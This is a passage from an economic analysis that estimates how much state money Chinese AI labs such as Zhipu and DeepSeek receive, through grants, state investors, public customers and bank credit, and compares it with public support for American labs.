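Zhipu also qualifies for two tax breaks. Some of its subsidiaries pay 15 percent tax on profits instead of the usual 25, and the company can deduct an extra 100 percent of qualifying research costs. According to its accounts, the extra deduction had a tax effect of 139 million yuan in 2025. But Zhipu lost 4.7 billion yuan that year and owed no income tax, so the deduction saved it no cash. It will save money only if Zhipu becomes profitable before the losses expire.

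### Public customers, investors and banks

Public customers provide more money than grants do, though they expect a product in return. ChinaTalk looked at Zhipu's on-premises sales, in which it installs a model on the customer's own machines. For the part of 2025 covered by the prospectus, 13.6 percent of this revenue came from telecommunications, an industry dominated by state-owned companies, and another 29.4 percent came from other public-sector clients. If those shares held for the whole year, these customers brought in about 230 million yuan, or nearly a third of Zhipu's total revenue. At the company's average margin on such work, about 112 million yuan would remain after the direct costs of serving them.

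Zhipu did not depend on one agency in 2025, since no single customer accounted for more than 10 percent of its revenue. According to ChinaTalk, Zhipu's second-largest customer is almost certainly the Ningxia branch of China Telecom. MiniMax has sought less government money than Zhipu and earns most from a companion app, Talkie. The largest dollar investor in MiniMax's stock-market listing is the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, which belongs to Abu Dhabi's government rather than China's.

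Investors supplied most of what Zhipu spent. The amount it owed to holders of redeemable shares rose by about 3.4 billion yuan in 2025. Roughly 0.9 billion of that was an accounting adjustment, leaving about 2.5 billion in new investment. Some of this came from local governments. Reuters reported in March 2025 that a group including state investors from Hangzhou had put in more than 1 billion yuan, and state-owned investors in Zhuhai and Chengdu followed with about 800 million. In July two Shanghai state investors announced another billion. The announced sums exceed the 2.5 billion in the accounts, so some of the money may have arrived later or in another form. Even so, state investors may well have supplied most of Zhipu's new capital that year.

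It is harder to tell how much state support Zhipu gets through bank credit. Its unsecured borrowing rose by 552 million yuan in 2025. At the end of the year it could borrow another 5.2 billion, more than the 4.5 billion it raised when it listed in Hong Kong the following January. The company doesn't name the banks, but the state controls China's largest ones. If Zhipu borrowed the full 5.2 billion at an interest rate five percentage points lower than a commercial lender would charge, it would save about 260 million yuan a year, well above the ceiling on grants. The five points are a guess, and a commercial lender might have refused to lend to a company with such losses.

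Suppliers also helped Zhipu by letting its unpaid computing bills grow from 269 million yuan to 727 million, an increase nearly three times the grant estimate. ChinaTalk reports that all the cloud suppliers on Zhipu's disclosed list are Chinese, but waiting a few months for payment is normal business practice and doesn't show that any of them was acting for the state.

| Source of money in 2025 | Million yuan | Compared with research spending | State's part |
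|---|---|---|---|
| Grants (ceiling) | 160 | 5% | All |
| Gross profit on telecoms and public customers (estimate) | 112 | 4% | Mostly ordinary sales |
| Gross profit on other customers (estimate) | 185 | 6% | None known |
| Growth in unpaid computing bills | 458 | 14% | Unknown |
| Additional bank loans | 552 | 17% | Unknown |
| New redeemable shares (estimate) | 2,459 | 77% | Probably large |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because the money also paid for sales and administration. State support for Zhipu equals about 5 percent of its research spending if only grants count, but it could equal well over half if it includes money from any investor, customer or lender that a government controls.

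State investors may not have given up anything. Zhipu was worth about $6.6 billion at its listing price, and by the summer its market value had passed DeepSeek's valuation. A city that bought shares in early 2025 has made a large profit on paper. Zhipu also needs such investors less now. Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026) describes a plan to raise 15 billion yuan, more than 90 times the estimated maximum of its 2025 grants.

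### The state fund in DeepSeek

DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in June 2026. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) reports that it raised about 50 billion yuan at a valuation of more than 350 billion yuan, including the new money. Those figures come from a regulatory filing by Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker that had invested indirectly through a fund. This makes them more reliable than most of what is known about DeepSeek's finances, though another report put the valuation at $59 billion instead of $52 billion.

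The terms are less certain. *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round* (Sun, 2026) relays foreign press reports that DeepSeek had not confirmed. According to these reports, DeepSeek's founder, Liang, invested 20 billion yuan himself. Most other investors had to join a partnership he controls, with no vote in DeepSeek and their money locked up for five years. The only exception was the National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state fund set up in 2025 with about 60 billion yuan. It invested 1 billion yuan directly, received a vote and is free of the lock-up. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* describes the same terms but relies on the same report in The Information, so it adds little confirmation.

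The state fund's share depends on what one divides by:

- Of the whole round: 1 / 50 = 2 percent
- Of the money that didn't come from Liang: 1 / 30 = 3.3 percent
- Of the company: 1 / 350 = 0.29 percent

In May, before the round closed, the press described a much larger state role. Lazarus (2026), in *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*, reported that the lead investor was a different state fund, the one that finances China's chipmakers. In the June reports, a smaller participant took that fund's place.

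A shareholder with 0.29 percent of the votes can't decide anything at DeepSeek. Under Chinese company law, the most important decisions, such as a merger or a change to the company's articles, need two thirds of the votes, so blocking one takes more than a third. A small shareholder can still attend meetings and ask to see the accounts. The fund could also sell its shares while other investors are locked in, which might embarrass DeepSeek.

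A small stake can carry more power than its share of the votes if a special agreement comes with it. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main subsidiary in China and appointed one of the subsidiary's directors. The reports on DeepSeek's funding round mention no board seat or veto, but if either exists, it would matter much more than the votes attached to the stake.

The government already had stronger ways to pressure DeepSeek than a shareholder's vote, including its control over public chatbots and foreign travel. But the terms suggest that the state fund had more bargaining power than Tencent. The fund got a vote for 1 billion yuan, while Tencent, one of the largest outside investors, reportedly got none.

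The investment was hardly a subsidy either. If the fund paid the same price per share as everyone else, the formula gives a subsidy of zero or slightly less, because the fund got better rights for its money. These percentages cover only the June round. If Liang resumes the later round he reportedly paused, the new shares will reduce the fund's percentage stake unless it buys some of them.

### The same categories in the United States

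American labs get little direct public money for research. Federal civilian agencies spend a few billion dollars a year on AI research, mostly through universities and public institutes. Since 2024 a pilot programme called the National AI Research Resource has also given academics access to computing power, some of it donated by technology companies.

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The financial columnist Robyn Mak put OpenAI's annualised revenue for 2025 at more than $13 billion and Anthropic's at $9 billion. Even if the Pentagon had paid the full $200 million within a year, it would have added about 1.5 percent to OpenAI's revenue and 2.2 percent to Anthropic's. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms in 2026 partly because it could afford to lose the contract. Zhipu relies far more on public-sector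 customers than OpenAI or Anthropic does.

The labs sometimes subsidise the government. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's access to its chatbot for one dollar. They presumably hoped to gain paying customers later, or goodwill.

Much larger sums go to the companies that own data centres. Federal agencies committed roughly $7 billion to cloud computing contracts in the 2022 fiscal year, according to Jernite and colleagues, who argue that this money goes mainly to the few companies that dominate the market. The contracts covered all kinds of computing, and most of the money had nothing to do with frontier models. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google are leading cloud providers that also own parts of Anthropic or OpenAI, and their cloud profits can help pay for their AI investments.

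States compete for data centres with tax exemptions. Virginia, which has more of them than any other state, gave up about $928 million in sales tax in the 2023 fiscal year, according to a review by the state legislature's auditors. That is more than the four Pentagon ceilings combined, though most of the buildings served ordinary cloud customers.

Federal tax law also helps. Since 2025 companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. A profitable company that buys $10 billion of chips saves $2.1 billion in tax at the 21 percent rate. Spreading the deduction over five years would eventually save the same amount, but getting it all at once is worth about $190 million more if money loses 5 percent of its value each year. That is nearly the maximum a lab could earn from its Pentagon contract. Google and Meta can use the deduction immediately because they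 are profitable. A lab with large losses is in the same position as Zhipu, although it may benefit if its cloud provider passes on some of the saving.

The US and Chinese governments both spend heavily on chipmaking. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in incentives for factories, and China's third national chip fund started in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. The two amounts aren't strictly comparable, because the US program mostly gives grants and the Chinese fund buys shares. The US government has also bought shares, taking about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion in August 2025. In percentage terms, that stake is about 35 times as large as the Chinese fund's stake in DeepSeek.

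| Form | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | At most about 5% of Zhipu's research spending | Mostly to universities |
| Shares | Local funds in Zhipu, a national fund in DeepSeek | About 10% of Intel |
| Purchases | Nearly a third of Zhipu's revenue | Defence contracts of up to $200 million per lab |
| Computing | City vouchers | Shared computing for academics |
| Power and land | Cheap electricity for data centres with Chinese chips | Federal sites offered for data centres |
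| Tax | Lower rates and extra research deductions | State sales-tax exemptions and faster deductions |
| Chipmaking | National funds | Factory grants and tax credits |
| Permits | Help from local officials | Faster federal approvals |

The American column is harder to convert into a figure for any one lab, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published accounts like Zhipu's when these contracts began. Jernite and colleagues wrote that both were preparing in June 2026 to list on the stock market. With a prospectus, it should be possible to repeat the Zhipu calculation for an American lab.

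### How private investment compares

Private investors put $109.1 billion into American AI companies in 2024 and $9.3 billion into Chinese ones, according to Stanford's 2025 AI Index. In March 2025, OpenAI alone agreed to a $40 billion round led by the Japanese group SoftBank, more than four times the Chinese total for 2024.

Chinese AI deals have been worth $10 billion to $11 billion a year since 2024, according to figures from the data company PitchBook reported by Lazarus. Government-linked investors took part in more than 140 of these deals in 2025, up from fewer than 10 a year before 2018. State investors are now common, but the number of deals doesn't show how much they invest. DeepSeek's round would count as one deal with a government-linked investor, although 98 percent of the money came from elsewhere. Even if governments had supplied half of the money in Chinese AI deals, that would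 be about $5 billion a year, less than 5 percent of American private investment in AI in 2024.

DeepSeek's round also shows how quickly these figures go out of date. The $7.4 billion round equaled about 70 percent of the value of Chinese AI deals in a normal year. Liang himself contributed close to $3 billion.

Some Chinese public money also replaces private money that governments have kept out. Since January 2025 the United States has restricted its investors from backing Chinese AI companies. Lazarus reports that in April 2026 China's main planning agency told Moonshot, ByteDance and another lab, StepFun, not to accept American capital without approval. Mak wrote that the fall in foreign investment had made it harder for Chinese startups to raise private money, while Beijing directed its own funding towards "hard tech" such as chips and aerospace. If a lab lost access to $500 million from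 American funds and then got $300 million from a Chinese city, the city's money would help, but the lab would still be worse off.

### What does the money change?

Public money changes a lab's work only if the lab would have acted differently without it. DeepSeek would almost certainly have done the same work anyway. Private investors were competing to join its funding round, its founder contributed 20 times as much as the state fund, and it had built its best-known models before the fund existed. State money may have mattered more to Zhipu. In January 2025 the United States put the company on a trade blacklist, which made it less attractive to foreign investors, and the investments from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu came two months later. Zhipu was then spending heavily and had not yet gone public. Without those investments it might have trained fewer models, although other Chinese technology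 companies might have provided the money instead.

Investors can also attach conditions. A city that invests usually wants jobs and a local office, which would change where Zhipu works more than what it builds. Research grants could affect which topics it works on, since a company normally earns them by completing an agreed project. Zhipu's annual results do not give the subjects of its projects, so it is unclear whether the sharp rise in deferred income in 2025 reflects work it had planned anyway or work that officials wanted.

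Better evidence on how governments influence innovation comes from another branch of AI. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied Chinese facial-recognition companies that worked for the police. A police contract might pull engineers away from commercial products, but it might also help them build such products, because police cameras produce enormous amounts of video and the company can reuse software trained on it.

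The researchers matched the companies with public records of government contracts and newly registered software. They sorted the software by its intended customer and used the number of surveillance cameras each police force had to estimate how much video it could collect. They then compared companies whose contracts gave access to a lot of video with those whose contracts gave access to little, before and after the contracts began.

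Suppose two companies have each released three commercial products before they win police contracts. Afterwards, the company with little video has released six in total, and the one with a lot has released nine. Both may have gained from the contracts' income and reputation and from the industry's growth, so the estimated effect of the data is the difference between them, three products. In the real records, too, the companies with more data went on to release substantially more commercial software.

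Cities with many cameras might hire companies that were about to grow faster anyway. Comparing each company with its own past accounts for lasting differences in quality but can't fully rule this out. Still, the study is good evidence that state contracts can change what AI companies develop, even for private customers.

The facial-recognition study is weaker evidence about Zhipu or DeepSeek. Both groups of companies it compared had police contracts, so the comparison measures the value of government data, not of government money. Facial-recognition companies needed police video and could hardly get it elsewhere, whereas language models learn mostly from text and code, which labs can collect without a state contract. Zhipu's public-sector customers also tend to want the model on their own machines for privacy, so Zhipu may never see the data its model handles. And the researchers counted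 software products, which is a poor measure of whether a company has advanced the frontier.

Public customers may also influence language models by asking for particular features. Zhipu adapts its on-premises models to each customer's instructions, and it has put a lot of work into making GLM-5 run well on Chinese chips, which state-owned customers are under pressure to buy. But Zhipu would have had a reason to do this anyway, because American rules limit its access to Nvidia's chips. Its private business is also growing faster, with cloud revenue almost quadrupling in 2025 while on-premises revenue doubled, and the company turned to coding in response to rival chatbots.

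Selling to the state doesn't necessarily make a lab better. ChinaTalk notes that iFlytek, which is partly state-owned and has many existing customers, had the largest share of China's language-model market in 2024. Yet few people list it among the country's leading labs.

In the United States, public support mainly makes computing a little cheaper for everyone who buys it. Virginia's exemption saves a data centre about 6 percent on its equipment. That might persuade a company to build in Virginia instead of a neighbouring state, or to buy slightly more chips, but no lab would choose a different attention method because of it. Chinese labs changed their designs when they couldn't get enough of the best chips at any price. To have the same effect, a subsidy would have to be far larger than any the US or Chinese government is known to give a lab.
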